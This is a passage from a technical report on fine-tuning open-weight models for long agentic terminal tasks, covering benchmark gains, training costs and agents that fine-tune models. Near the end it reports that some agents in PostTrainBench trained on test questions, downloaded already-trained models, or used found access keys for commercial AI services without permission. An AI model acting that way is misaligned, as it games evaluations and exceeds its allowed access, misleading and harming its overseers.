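The 47% improvement on Toolathlon reported in the abstract is a gain of 7.4 percentage points. The lowest nonzero Toolathlon score for any model is 0.9%, which suggests that each task is worth about 0.9 points and that GLM-4.6 solved about eight more tasks after training. Its score on a set of airline customer-service tasks fell by 2.3 points. Two Qwen3 models with about 30 billion parameters gained only about one point on average from the same 239 runs.

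The comparison with single changes is hard to trust as evidence that chains are essential. Training on acceptable runs of the same kind should not have cut the SWE-bench score from 60.8% to 16.6%, so something else probably went wrong. The SWE-smith result is easier to explain, because those runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and Wu and colleagues also found in Terminal-Universe that imitating weaker runs damages a good agent. The team got better evidence for long chains by completing unfinished ones, which increased the average run from 59,000 to 85,000 tokens and raised some scores by up to 8% of their previous value.

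### TerminalHorizon

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) presented TerminalHorizon, a system that automatically creates long terminal tasks. One agent researches a real professional problem and builds a working environment around it. A second agent, which had no part in building the task, then tries to solve it. Its attempt often reveals that the environment already contains the important part of the solution. For example, if a task is supposed to require writing a core function but the files already contain that function, the agent may only have to change one number. The system removes such shortcuts and tries again.

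Once a task works, the system extends it with requirements that depend on earlier results. This produced 1,535 tasks in 25 professional fields, including chip design, payroll and astronomy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, attempted each task twice in the Terminus 2 harness. The team preferred it to GLM-5.2 because it repeated itself less and passed 50% of a 100-task sample, while GLM-5.2 passed 44%.

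GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, then reviewed the runs without knowing which had succeeded. It rejected runs that exploited leaked answers or repeatedly ignored terminal output, but could keep failed runs that contained useful diagnosis. This left 2,852 runs, many of them probably failures, with a mean of 53 turns and a median of 40. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved tasks from nine other collections, it averaged only 4 to 16 turns.

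Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on these runs, and its scores rose on all 12 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | 46.3% | 55.0% | 8.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6% | 55.8% | 14.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.8% | 60.7% | 13.9 |
| AutomationBench (office automation) | 5.5% | 17.2% | 11.7 |
| VitaBench (deliveries, shops and travel) | 20.5% | 31.8% | 11.3 |
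| τ²-bench, airline customer service | 79.0% | 84.5% | 5.5 |
| τ²-bench, retail customer service | 84.9% | 87.5% | 2.6 |
| MATH-500 | 96.9% | 98.9% | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3% | 97.3% | 1.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 96.7% | 3.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 6.6 |
| KOR-Bench (ciphers) | 90.1% | 91.2% | 1.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is more reliable than the one on 2.0. The 2.0 starting score of 41.6% comes from Alibaba's own description of the model, so the test conditions may have differed. For 2.1, Zou and colleagues tested both models three times each in the same harness, and their starting score of 46.8% is close to the 46.2% that Wu and colleagues measured. The gain of 13.9 points equals about 12 of the 89 tasks, too many to attribute to chance.

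The improvements in office automation and VitaBench are nearly as large, even though those tasks don't use a terminal. This suggests that the model learned general working habits. The mathematics results are much weaker evidence, because the gain is only two problems out of 30 on AIME 2025 and one on AIME 2024. They show at most that the training didn't harm the model's mathematical ability.

It is less certain that the length of the runs caused the gain. The final model scored 3 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than Terminal-Universe's model, which was trained from the same base on more than ten times as many runs. But 3 points amounts to fewer than three tasks, and the two projects used different teachers. Zou and colleagues also didn't train on an equal number of short runs from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which would have isolated the effect of length. Scores were still rising when they increased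 the training set from 1,000 runs to nearly 3,000, so a larger set might raise them further.

### Twelve hours of research

The Terminal-Bench tests allowed three hours per task. To study longer work, Zou and colleagues gave both versions of the model four problems from RSI-Exam. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, but none of the four problems involves building an AI model. Each version could work for up to 12 hours on each problem, and a hidden test scored its final submission from 0 to 100.

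| Problem | Base model's score | Tuned model's score | Hours used by base model | Hours used by tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning routes for a warehouse robot | 14.6 | 39.7 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Estimating seabed friction from tides | 27.4 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 12.0 |
| Playing the number puzzle 2048 | 37.5 | 45.3 | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| Combining 3D scans of a scene | 21.9 | 49.0 | 0.2 | 12.0 |

In the scanning problem, the agent had to merge noisy scans from several viewpoints, with no correct answer to check against. The base model invented a measure of quality based on how close points were to one chosen scan. It scored well on this measure and stopped after 12 minutes, although its method left out any surface that the chosen scan didn't show. The tuned model tried a similar measure and scored even higher, but then checked whether it was merely copying one view by testing how well its result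 covered a scan it had left out. It found large gaps and changed its approach.

In the robot problem, both models worked for most of the time and found almost equally good solutions. On the public examples, where fewer button presses are better, the base model's best version averaged 286 presses and the tuned model's final version averaged 281. But the base model later removed the part of its program that had saved the most presses and submitted a version that averaged 466. A harness that automatically kept the best version would have closed most of this gap without fine-tuning.

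These cases are encouraging examples rather than a measurement, because there are only four, the team chose them, and each model attempted each one only once. In three of them, the base model also stopped with more than ten hours left, so the scores reflect both the ability to solve the problem and the tendency to keep working.

Stopping early is common even among much stronger models. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, agents ended 91% of runs by submitting their work, and in 59% of runs they had more than a tenth of the time left. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 used the least time of seven models on research tasks, apparently because they often stopped early.

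A tester can counteract this without changing the weights. *OWE-Bench* found that the time limit stated in the instructions affects how long agents work and how well they score. Early in a run, the KLong harness blocks the command that ends the task. A tester could also restart the base model whenever it stops, which would have allowed it almost 60 attempts of 12 minutes at the scanning problem in twelve hours.

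Several short attempts sometimes beat one long one. *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with two or four shorter runs that used the same total computing time, on six tasks that involved speeding up AI software. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with shorter runs on three. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the tuned Qwen model's advantage came from new skill and how much from persistence that a better harness could have supplied.

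### Length in human hours

The time horizon measures how long a task would take a skilled person. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) stresses that it is not the time an agent can work unattended. A 12-hour run therefore doesn't imply a 12-hour horizon, because the agent might spend 12 hours on something an expert could do in one.

No third-party fine-tune of an open-weight model appears to have a published time horizon in human hours. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated horizons for released open-weight models, but only when they answered without written reasoning. The best, Kimi K2.5, reached 1.1 minutes, a result that is little guide to how agents perform when they can reason and use tools. One obstacle to measuring longer horizons is a shortage of suitable tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that more benchmarks would have to report how long people take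 to complete their tasks.

If every task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 took a person the same amount of time and agents failed at a constant rate, the TerminalHorizon gain from 46.8% to 60.7% would make the time horizon about 1.5 times as long. With Hamilton's estimate of k = 0.6 instead of a constant failure rate, the horizon would be about twice as long. These figures are rough because the real tasks differ greatly in length and difficulty. A proper estimate would require running both versions of the model on tasks that people have been timed on.

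## How far a released model's score moves, and at what cost

Without time horizons for fine-tuned models, benchmark scores before and after training are still the best measure of how far outsiders can improve a released model. The size of a gain depends on the starting model, the harness and the number of test tasks as well as on the training, so comparing gains takes some care.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

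The table covers fine-tunes of two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B from 2025 and Qwen3.5-27B from February 2026. Raoof and colleagues, who built OpenThoughts-Agent, tested each model in both Terminus 2 and its original harness and reported the higher score. They did the same for SERA, another team's fine-tune. Pi and colleagues built Nemotron-Terminal. The Terminal-World, Meta-Task and CLI-Universe projects also generate terminal tasks for training. Their scores come from a list by Zou and colleagues, which doesn't include their starting scores.

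| Fine-tune | Base model | Training runs | Benchmark | Harness | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-Agent | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 | SWE-bench Verified | Better of two | 29.1% | 54.0% | 24.9 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Better of two | 7.5% | 26.2% | 18.7 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 | Average of seven | Better of two | 22.8% | 44.8% | 22.0 |
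| SERA | Qwen3-32B | 25,000 | SWE-bench Verified | Better of two | 29.1% | 49.4% | 20.3 |
| SERA | Qwen3-32B | 25,000 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Better of two | 7.5% | 9.7% | 2.2 |
| Nemotron-Terminal | Qwen3-32B | 490,500 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2 | 3.4% | 27.4% | 24.0 |
| Terminal-World | Qwen3-32B | 5,700 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2 | – | 31.5% | – |
| Meta-Task | Qwen3-32B | 3,200 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2 | – | 31.8% | – |
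| CLI-Universe | Qwen3-32B | 6,000 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2 | – | 33.4% | – |
| Terminal-Universe | Qwen3.5-27B | 32,000 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2 | 41.6% | 52.8% | 11.2 |
| TerminalHorizon | Qwen3.5-27B | 2,852 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2 | 41.6% | 55.8% | 14.2 |
| Terminal-Universe | Qwen3.5-27B | 32,000 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 46.2% | 58.1% | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Universe | Qwen3.5-27B | 32,000 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Code | 47.8% | 58.2% | 10.4 |
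| TerminalHorizon | Qwen3.5-27B | 2,852 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 46.8% | 60.7% | 13.9 |

OpenThoughts-Agent's average score across seven benchmarks almost doubled, but the gains on individual benchmarks ranged from 3.5 points on a code-editing test to 41 points on MedAgentBench, where an agent works with simulated patient records.

SERA (soft-verified efficient repository agents), a project of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), trains agents to work on software projects. It used a quarter as many training examples as OpenThoughts-Agent and achieved about four-fifths as large a gain on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it gained about two tasks out of 89, which could be chance. A team that wants an agent for one kind of work may therefore need much less data than a team that wants a generally capable agent.

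Larger models can gain as much as smaller ones. Zou and colleagues applied the TerminalHorizon training to two larger Qwen3.5 models, one with 35 billion parameters (3 billion used per token) and one with 122 billion (10 billion used per token). Their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 13.1 and 15.0 points, compared with 13.9 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The 27-billion-parameter model's score rose in 11 of the benchmark's 16 task categories, including security and system administration, and fell in none.

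### A newer release beats the fine-tunes of an older one

Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5-27B solved 41.6% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 without further training. The best fine-tune of Qwen3-32B in the table solved 33.4%, although the older model is slightly larger. A fine-tune of the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B solved 31.0%, in a different harness. If Qwen3-32B started at 7.5%, the best fine-tuning by outside groups closed about three-quarters of the gap between it and Qwen3.5-27B.

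These scores come from several teams, but Wu and colleagues found the same ranking when they tested some of the models themselves. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they measured 46.2% for the unmodified Qwen3.5-27B, 30.7% for OpenThoughts-Agent and 27.9% for Nemotron-Terminal.

The difference was even clearer on EvoCode-Bench v2, which has 26 coding tasks. Each task is a series of 5 to 15 requests that an agent handles in the same workspace. The stricter of its two scores credits a run only for the requests it completes before its first failure. Qwen3.5-27B, without further fine-tuning, scored 6.3%, and both fine-tunes of the older model scored zero. The other score gives partial credit for each check that passes. On that score, Qwen3.5-27B reached 67.8%, OpenThoughts-Agent 19.7% and Nemotron-Terminal 13.7%. Part of this gap may come from the length of the sessions, because Raoof and colleagues trained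 on sequences of at most 32,768 tokens.

Four of the six fine-tunes of Qwen3-32B in the table appeared between May and July 2026, after Alibaba had released Qwen3.5 in February. By then, anyone who wanted the most capable agent of that size could have downloaded the newer model. Raoof and colleagues stayed with Qwen3 throughout so that their experiments would be comparable with one another. The large gains on Qwen3-32B are therefore better evidence about training data than about the strongest agent available at the time.

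The newer model's score also rose after release. In August 2026, RST, which builds long tasks by repeatedly extending shorter ones, reported 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for a fine-tune of Qwen3.5-27B. Terminal-Universe reported 52.8% in September, and TerminalHorizon reported 55.8% in October. The best published score for this set of weights thus rose by 14 points in the eight months after release, with about half of the increase in the last two months.

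Some attempts achieved much less. FACET-Terminal, a fine-tune of the same model on 1,200 runs, reached 47.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, only about one point above the score Wu and colleagues measured for the original model. When Wu and colleagues trained the model to imitate old public runs, its score fell by 10 points. So a single disappointing fine-tune is weak evidence that a model has little room to improve.

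### Comparing gains from different starting points

OpenThoughts-Agent gained 18.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalHorizon gained 14.2, but they started from very different scores. A model scoring 7.5% can improve a lot and still solve few more tasks, because most are far beyond it, whereas a small improvement near 50% can change the outcome of many borderline tasks.

Log-odds allow for this difference. If a model solves a share p of the tasks, its odds of success are p/(1 − p), and

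log-odds(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

A simple model of testing explains why this scale is useful. Give an agent an ability a and a task a difficulty d, and let the agent succeed with probability

1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

Raising an agent's ability by 1 then adds 1 to its log-odds of success on every task. If all tasks were equally difficult, that would raise one agent's success rate from 7.5% to 18% (about 11 points) and another's from 41.6% to 66% (about 24 points).

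| Fine-tune and benchmark | Scores | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-Agent, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% to 26.2% | 0.08 | 0.36 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% to 54.0% | 0.41 | 1.17 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| TerminalHorizon, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6% to 55.8% | 0.71 | 1.26 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Terminal-Universe, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6% to 52.8% | 0.71 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

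On this scale, the older model improved more than twice as much on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If TerminalHorizon's odds had also risen 4.4-fold, it would have scored about 76%.

The most likely reason is that Alibaba had already trained Qwen3.5 for agentic work before release. It presented the model as a step towards "native multimodal agents", so Qwen3.5 had probably received much more of this training than Qwen3-32B and had fewer basic habits left to learn. METR's results with GPT-4 also supported this explanation.

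The comparison has other possible explanations. The tasks that Qwen3.5-27B still failed were presumably harder than those Qwen3-32B failed, and the simple model accounts for this only if task difficulties are spread evenly. The projects also used different teachers and data. Log-odds are also very sensitive to the starting score when it is low. A score of 7.5% is fewer than seven tasks out of 89, and two tasks more or fewer would change the gain of 1.5 by 0.3 to 0.4.

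Log-odds better measure how effective the training was, but the percentage-point gain is often more useful for a safety assessment. If a model already solves 42% of a set of dangerous tasks, 14 more points could matter a great deal, even if the training was less effective than an older model's.

### How the baseline changes the gain

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Pi and colleagues measured 3.4% for Qwen3-32B and 27.4% for the trained model, Nemotron-Terminal. Raoof and colleagues later measured 7.5% and 25.1%. The starting score was about four points higher and the final score about two points lower, so the gain fell from 24.0 points to 17.6, or from 2.4 to 1.4 in log-odds, even though the trained model's weights were the same in both measurements.

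A large part of such differences can come from the harness, because only the fine-tuned model has been trained on the format the harness requires. In Terminus 2, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B into the 8-billion-parameter version of OpenThoughts-Agent raised its score on 100 SWE-bench tasks from 5.3% to 39.7%, a gain of 34.4 points. On all 500 tasks, with each model in its better harness, the score rose from 13.2% to 38.9%, a gain of 25.7 points. The scores after training are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference between the two gains comes from the original model's trouble with Terminus 2.

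Taking the better of two harnesses changes the definition of the gain. With the notation from the start of the report, where S(M, T, H) is the share of tasks T that model M solves in harness H, the gain becomes

G_best = max over H of S(M′, T, H) − max over H of S(M, T, H).

The untrained model M and the fine-tuned model M′ may achieve their best scores in different harnesses, so G_best no longer isolates the effect of the weights in one fixed setting. But it is often the more useful number for a safety test, because a competent tester would try several harnesses before release and then need to know how much fine-tuning adds to the best score they found. Taking the maximum introduces a slight upward bias, since the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to have been lucky, but the bias affects both terms.

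Qwen3.5-27B had much less trouble with an unfamiliar harness. Wu and colleagues measured its score at 46.2% in Terminus 2 and 47.8% in Claude Code. They fine-tuned it on solutions that a teacher model had produced only in Claude Code, but its score rose slightly more in Terminus 2, which learning the format of one harness cannot explain.

Even a good score can be impossible to interpret without a baseline from the same harness. TMax-27B, which Ivison and colleagues built on Qwen3.6-27B, scored 42.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in its own harness. That is barely above the 41.6% that the older Qwen3.5-27B scored without further training in a different harness, Terminus 2. The list by Zou and colleagues has no score for the original Qwen3.6-27B, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

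Chance adds further uncertainty. If a model attempts each of n tasks once and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 89 tasks, this is 5.3 points when p is 50% and 4.7 points when p is 26%. Repeating each task reduces the error from chance variation between attempts. Wu and colleagues ran each of their Terminal-Bench tests six times, and individual runs of the untouched model in Terminus 2 varied by about 4 points, so the average of six is uncertain by about 1.6 points. Repetition does not reduce the error from the choice of tasks, and another set of 89 might favour a different model.

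Comparing scores before and after training on the same tasks is more reliable than the formula implies, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Gains of 10 points or more, averaged over several runs, are therefore real improvements on these benchmarks. The ranking of the best Qwen3-32B fine-tunes is uncertain, because Terminal-World, Meta-Task and CLI-Universe score within two tasks of one another.

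### What the training costs

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes. Two of them go into the model's predictions and four into working out how to adjust the weights. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is about

C = 6 × N × D.

Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model with three passes over 10,000 runs of 20,000 tokens each means processing 600 million tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Pre-training the same model on 36 trillion tokens, the figure usually given for Qwen3, takes about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 60,000 times as many. This ratio depends only on the token counts, because the number of parameters is the same in both cases.

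An Nvidia H100, a chip many companies use for AI training, can in theory perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision. At 40% of that speed, the training in the example would take about 80 GPU-hours. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, assume that renting an H100 costs $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the training would cost $200 to $240.

The next table applies the formula to real projects. The token counts include repeated passes through the data. The OpenThoughts-Agent count is based on about 14,700 tokens per run, the average in one of the team's experiments. The TerminalHorizon count is based on the maximum run length of 262,144 tokens, so it is certainly too high.

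| Training | Parameters | Tokens processed | Operations | GPU-hours at 40% of an H100's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 32 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 80 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, one experiment | 8 billion | 1.0 billion | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 34 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, final model | 32 billion | 7.3 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 980 |
| Terminal-Universe | 27 billion | 2.8 billion | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 320 |
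| TerminalHorizon | 27 billion | at most 2.2 billion | at most 3.6 × 10²⁰ | at most 250 |
| Pre-training on 36 trillion tokens | 32 billion | 36,000 billion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 million |

Actual training can take much longer than estimated. Raoof and colleagues reported 160 GPU-hours for each experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, almost five times the estimate. Their appendix gives about four hours on 24 machines with four chips each, which would be 384 GPU-hours. It gives about five hours on the same number of machines for the final 32-billion-parameter model, or 480 GPU-hours, half the estimate. These timings are hard to reconcile with each other, but at the same hourly price, none of them would put the cost above $1,500. Even the higher estimate for the final model comes to less than $3,000.

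The formula also omits the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which grows quickly with the length of a run, so it understates the compute needed for long runs like TerminalHorizon's. Zou and colleagues trained on 144 Nvidia H20 chips in 18 machines but did not say for how long, so their total compute is unknown. A cluster of that size is useful partly for its memory, because very long runs need far more memory than the weights alone take up.

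Memory may limit small teams more than the price of computing time does. They can work around this with smaller models or shorter runs. For *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on eight Nvidia A100 chips, an older type, with runs of up to 32,768 tokens.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N in the formula is the number used. The Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters uses 10 billion per token, so training it on the same data takes fewer operations than training the 27-billion-parameter model. Training it still requires enough memory for all 122 billion. The price of fine-tuning therefore does not rise in proportion to a model's total size, although the amount of hardware someone has to rent does.

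Reinforcement learning takes more compute than supervised training because the model has to produce its own attempts during training. Raoof and colleagues' main RL run on the 8-billion-parameter model used 24 A100 chips for about 46 hours, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours. In 48 training steps, the model made nearly 25,000 attempts in live environments, with up to 280 running at once. RL on a model this size can therefore take about seven times as many GPU-hours as supervised training on 10,000 recorded runs, not counting the machines that host the environments.

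### What the data and the recipe cost

Collecting training runs can cost much more than training on them. Yang and colleagues capped each attempt at $2, so they may have spent as much as $36,000 on the runs for SWE-smith. At $2 each, the 10,000 runs in the example would cost $20,000, nearly a hundred times the cost of training on them. The $2 figure is a limit rather than an average, but longer runs by stronger models can cost more. Rank and colleagues describe one attempt in which Claude Opus 4.5 took 104 turns and cost $4.62.

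Discarded runs add to the cost. Wu and colleagues had their teacher model attempt about 42,200 tasks within one workspace or across two, and kept the 28,900 runs that passed every test. Adding the failed runs to the training data made little difference on the easier tasks, where the student scored 56.0% with them and 56.4% without them. On the harder tasks, it lowered the score from 55.4% to 53.2%.

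Creating the tasks used to take a lot of manual work and storage. For example, SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks took 200 hours of manual work and 6 terabytes. Liang and colleagues produced 2,308 comparable tasks automatically in 30 hours, using 639 gigabytes.

The team saved the most by reusing environments. A project's dependencies usually change much more slowly than its code, so they built one environment per project per quarter and loaded the right version of the code into it. When a shared environment failed to build, they built one for the individual version instead. They then ran each project's tests on pairs of versions from before and after real code changes, and kept a pair only if the change fixed at least one failing test and broke none. About 2% of the 102,582 pairs they tested met both conditions.

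Finding a good recipe is probably the largest expense. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 task sources by training a model on each. At 160 GPU-hours per model, the training took about 15,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $40,000 at H100 rental prices. The teacher also had to generate some 950,000 runs, and this comparison was only one stage of the project.

Later teams don't have to repeat that search. They can use the published recipe and runs and go straight to training, which costs a few thousand dollars at most. A developer that estimates before release what outsiders would spend to improve its model should therefore count only the work they would still have to do. That is now very little for ordinary programming and terminal tasks, but for a skill that no published dataset covers, they would have to pay for tasks, a capable teacher model and probably several failed attempts.

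### AI agents as fine-tuners

Fine-tuning also takes expertise, and AI agents have begun to supply some of it. In March 2026, *PostTrainBench* measured how well agents could fine-tune a model from start to finish. Rank and colleagues gave each agent a small language model that had only been pre-trained, a benchmark on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one H100, but no training data or starter code. The agents could choose any method but were not allowed to train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another language model checked for violations, and an agent that broke these rules received the original model's score.

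The four models had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the seven benchmarks covered mathematics, science, programming, function calling, creative writing and health advice. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' post-trained versions averaged 51.1%.

Some of this improvement did not require training. Rank and colleagues also tested the untrained models with a few worked examples in the prompt and without the usual chat format:

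| Benchmark | Untrained, no examples | Untrained, with examples | Fine-tuned by Claude Opus 4.6 | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
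| Weighted average of all seven | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Prompting alone added 10.6 points, about two-thirds of the 15.7 points that Claude Opus 4.6 added by fine-tuning. On school mathematics and Python functions, prompting worked better than Claude's fine-tuning. The starting scores were low partly because the models did not always give answers in the expected form. On the multiple-choice science questions, they started well below the 25% that guessing would give.

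On the function-calling benchmark, by contrast, examples in the prompt hardly helped, while fine-tuning raised the score from almost zero to 75.9%. This benchmark accounts for about a third of the agent's total gain, even though it has the lowest weight in the average. It requires a tool call with exactly the right form and values, which suits brief training on a narrow format.

On function calling, agents sometimes did better than professional teams. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version. The developers had to prepare their models for conversation, safety and many kinds of work, whereas the agents had only one score to raise. Someone who fine-tunes a released model for a single harmful purpose would have the same advantage.

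In one published attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B better at writing Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test questions, and began training on about 203,000 examples. That run timed out after nearly six hours with 38% of the training done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a shorter run, then added a missing configuration file that the model needed to load. With less than an hour left, it started a final run on 30,000 examples. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3% in 9 hours and 20 minutes.

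Such attempts are cheap. Ten hours on an H100 cost up to $30. The fees for Claude Opus 4.6 were $600 to $750, apparently for all 28 combinations of model and benchmark, or about $25 for each. Results varied considerably between attempts, so someone with a few hundred dollars could run several and keep the best model.

The agents also needed supervision. Some trained on the test set or downloaded a model that was already post-trained instead of training their own. Others found access keys for commercial AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. A person who only wants a capable model may not mind if the agent downloads one, but training on the test questions produces a high score without the skill the test is meant to measure.

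Newer agents did much better than slightly older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, averaged 17.1%. The harness also affected scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's harness and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since March, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do.

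None of the seven benchmarks in *PostTrainBench* involves long tasks in a live environment. To produce something like OpenThoughts-Agent, an agent would have to find suitable tasks, obtain thousands of good runs and train a much larger model. Training alone would take about 80 GPU-hours in the 32-billion-parameter example, eight times the limit in *PostTrainBench*. An agent that downloaded published runs could skip most of the other steps, but *PostTrainBench* did not test whether it could do the rest.

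## Where the gains do not carry over

A gain on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench can overstate how much a model's general skill has improved. The training may help with only one kind of task, and the model may be able to pass the test from memory or with poor work. The model may also lose abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure, or succeed too inconsistently to be useful.

### Specialisation

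In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models only to repair Python software. They collected 18,409 tasks from real code changes and made another 13,710 by inserting bugs. The teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempted the tasks in the OpenHands harness with only four tools. The team kept about 14,100 successful runs and another 4,000 in which the teacher found the right file but failed to fix the bug. Including these failures raised the score by 1.2 points. The training loss excluded actions that caused errors, so that the student wouldn't learn to repeat them. The team reported 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified for the 8-billion-parameter model and 52.6% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

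Raoof and colleagues tested the smaller model on other kinds of work and compared it with their own OpenThoughts-Agent model, which is the same size but was trained on more varied tasks. The finance test requires an agent to find answers in company filings.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | SWE-Lego | OpenThoughts-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 13.2% | 37.6% | 38.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 10.9% |
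| Function calling | 34.4% | 75.3% | 65.9% |
| MedAgentBench (patient records) | 3.8% | 5.0% | 36.2% |
| Finance | 1.3% | 1.3% | 17.3% |

SWE-Lego almost tripled its base model's score on software repair but made no clear progress on terminal tasks, patient records or finance. It scored below the base model on Terminal-Bench, but with about two successes against six in 267 attempts each, this is not good evidence of harm. The narrow training did carry over to function calling, where the score more than doubled, probably because practice with OpenHands' tools taught the model to write tool calls correctly.

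Narrow training improved a wider range of skills in larger models than in smaller ones. All the fine-tunes in the next table started from Qwen3-32B. Other teams trained SA-SWE and DeepSWE with RL on about 4,500 software tasks each. GAIA tests general assistant tasks, such as finding and combining facts.

| Model | Main training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Code editing | Function calling | Patient records | GAIA | Finance |
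|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | – | 29.1% | 7.5% | 28.9% | 68.3% | 6.8% | 9.7% | 9.3% |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | Mixed tasks | 54.0% | 26.2% | 32.4% | 85.9% | 47.8% | 23.6% | 44.0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal | Terminal tasks | 41.9% | 25.1% | 24.9% | 69.1% | 62.6% | 22.3% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Lego | Software repair | 51.0% | 16.1% | 30.1% | 81.0% | 36.2% | 12.9% | 15.3% |
| SA-SWE | Software repair, RL | 39.4% | 16.2% | 17.3% | 74.8% | 15.8% | 11.5% | 13.3% |
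| DeepSWE | Software repair, RL | 42.2% | 4.9% | 27.3% | 77.2% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 10.0% |

The larger SWE-Lego model improved on all seven benchmarks and doubled its score on Terminal-Bench. OpenThoughts-Agent improved even more widely, gaining 41 points on patient records, 35 on finance and 18 on function calling. Raoof and colleagues did not use the five benchmarks on the right of the table to choose their training data.

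Part of the gain on patient records probably reflects a low baseline. Qwen3-32B scored 6.8% on that test, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model of the same size, scored 37.4%. Qwen3-32B is unlikely to be that much worse at the work itself, so it may have struggled with the harness or the answer format. The finance gain is harder to explain this way because the older model scored only 14.7% on the finance test.

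The results also don't show that a mixture of sources is essential. Nemotron-Terminal was trained mainly for terminal work, yet it did better than OpenThoughts-Agent on patient records and almost as well on finance. Terminal tasks cover many subjects, and an agent that can explore files, run programs and react to errors can use those skills elsewhere.

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer more directly. They divided about 3,500 terminal tasks into eight domains. After an initial stage of SFT, they trained versions of Qwen3-8B with RL on different sets of these domains. Cutting the number of domains from eight to four did not lower the overall score on about 300 held-out tasks. A version trained on only two domains, debugging and systems work, improved less but still got better at data processing and numerical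 tasks.

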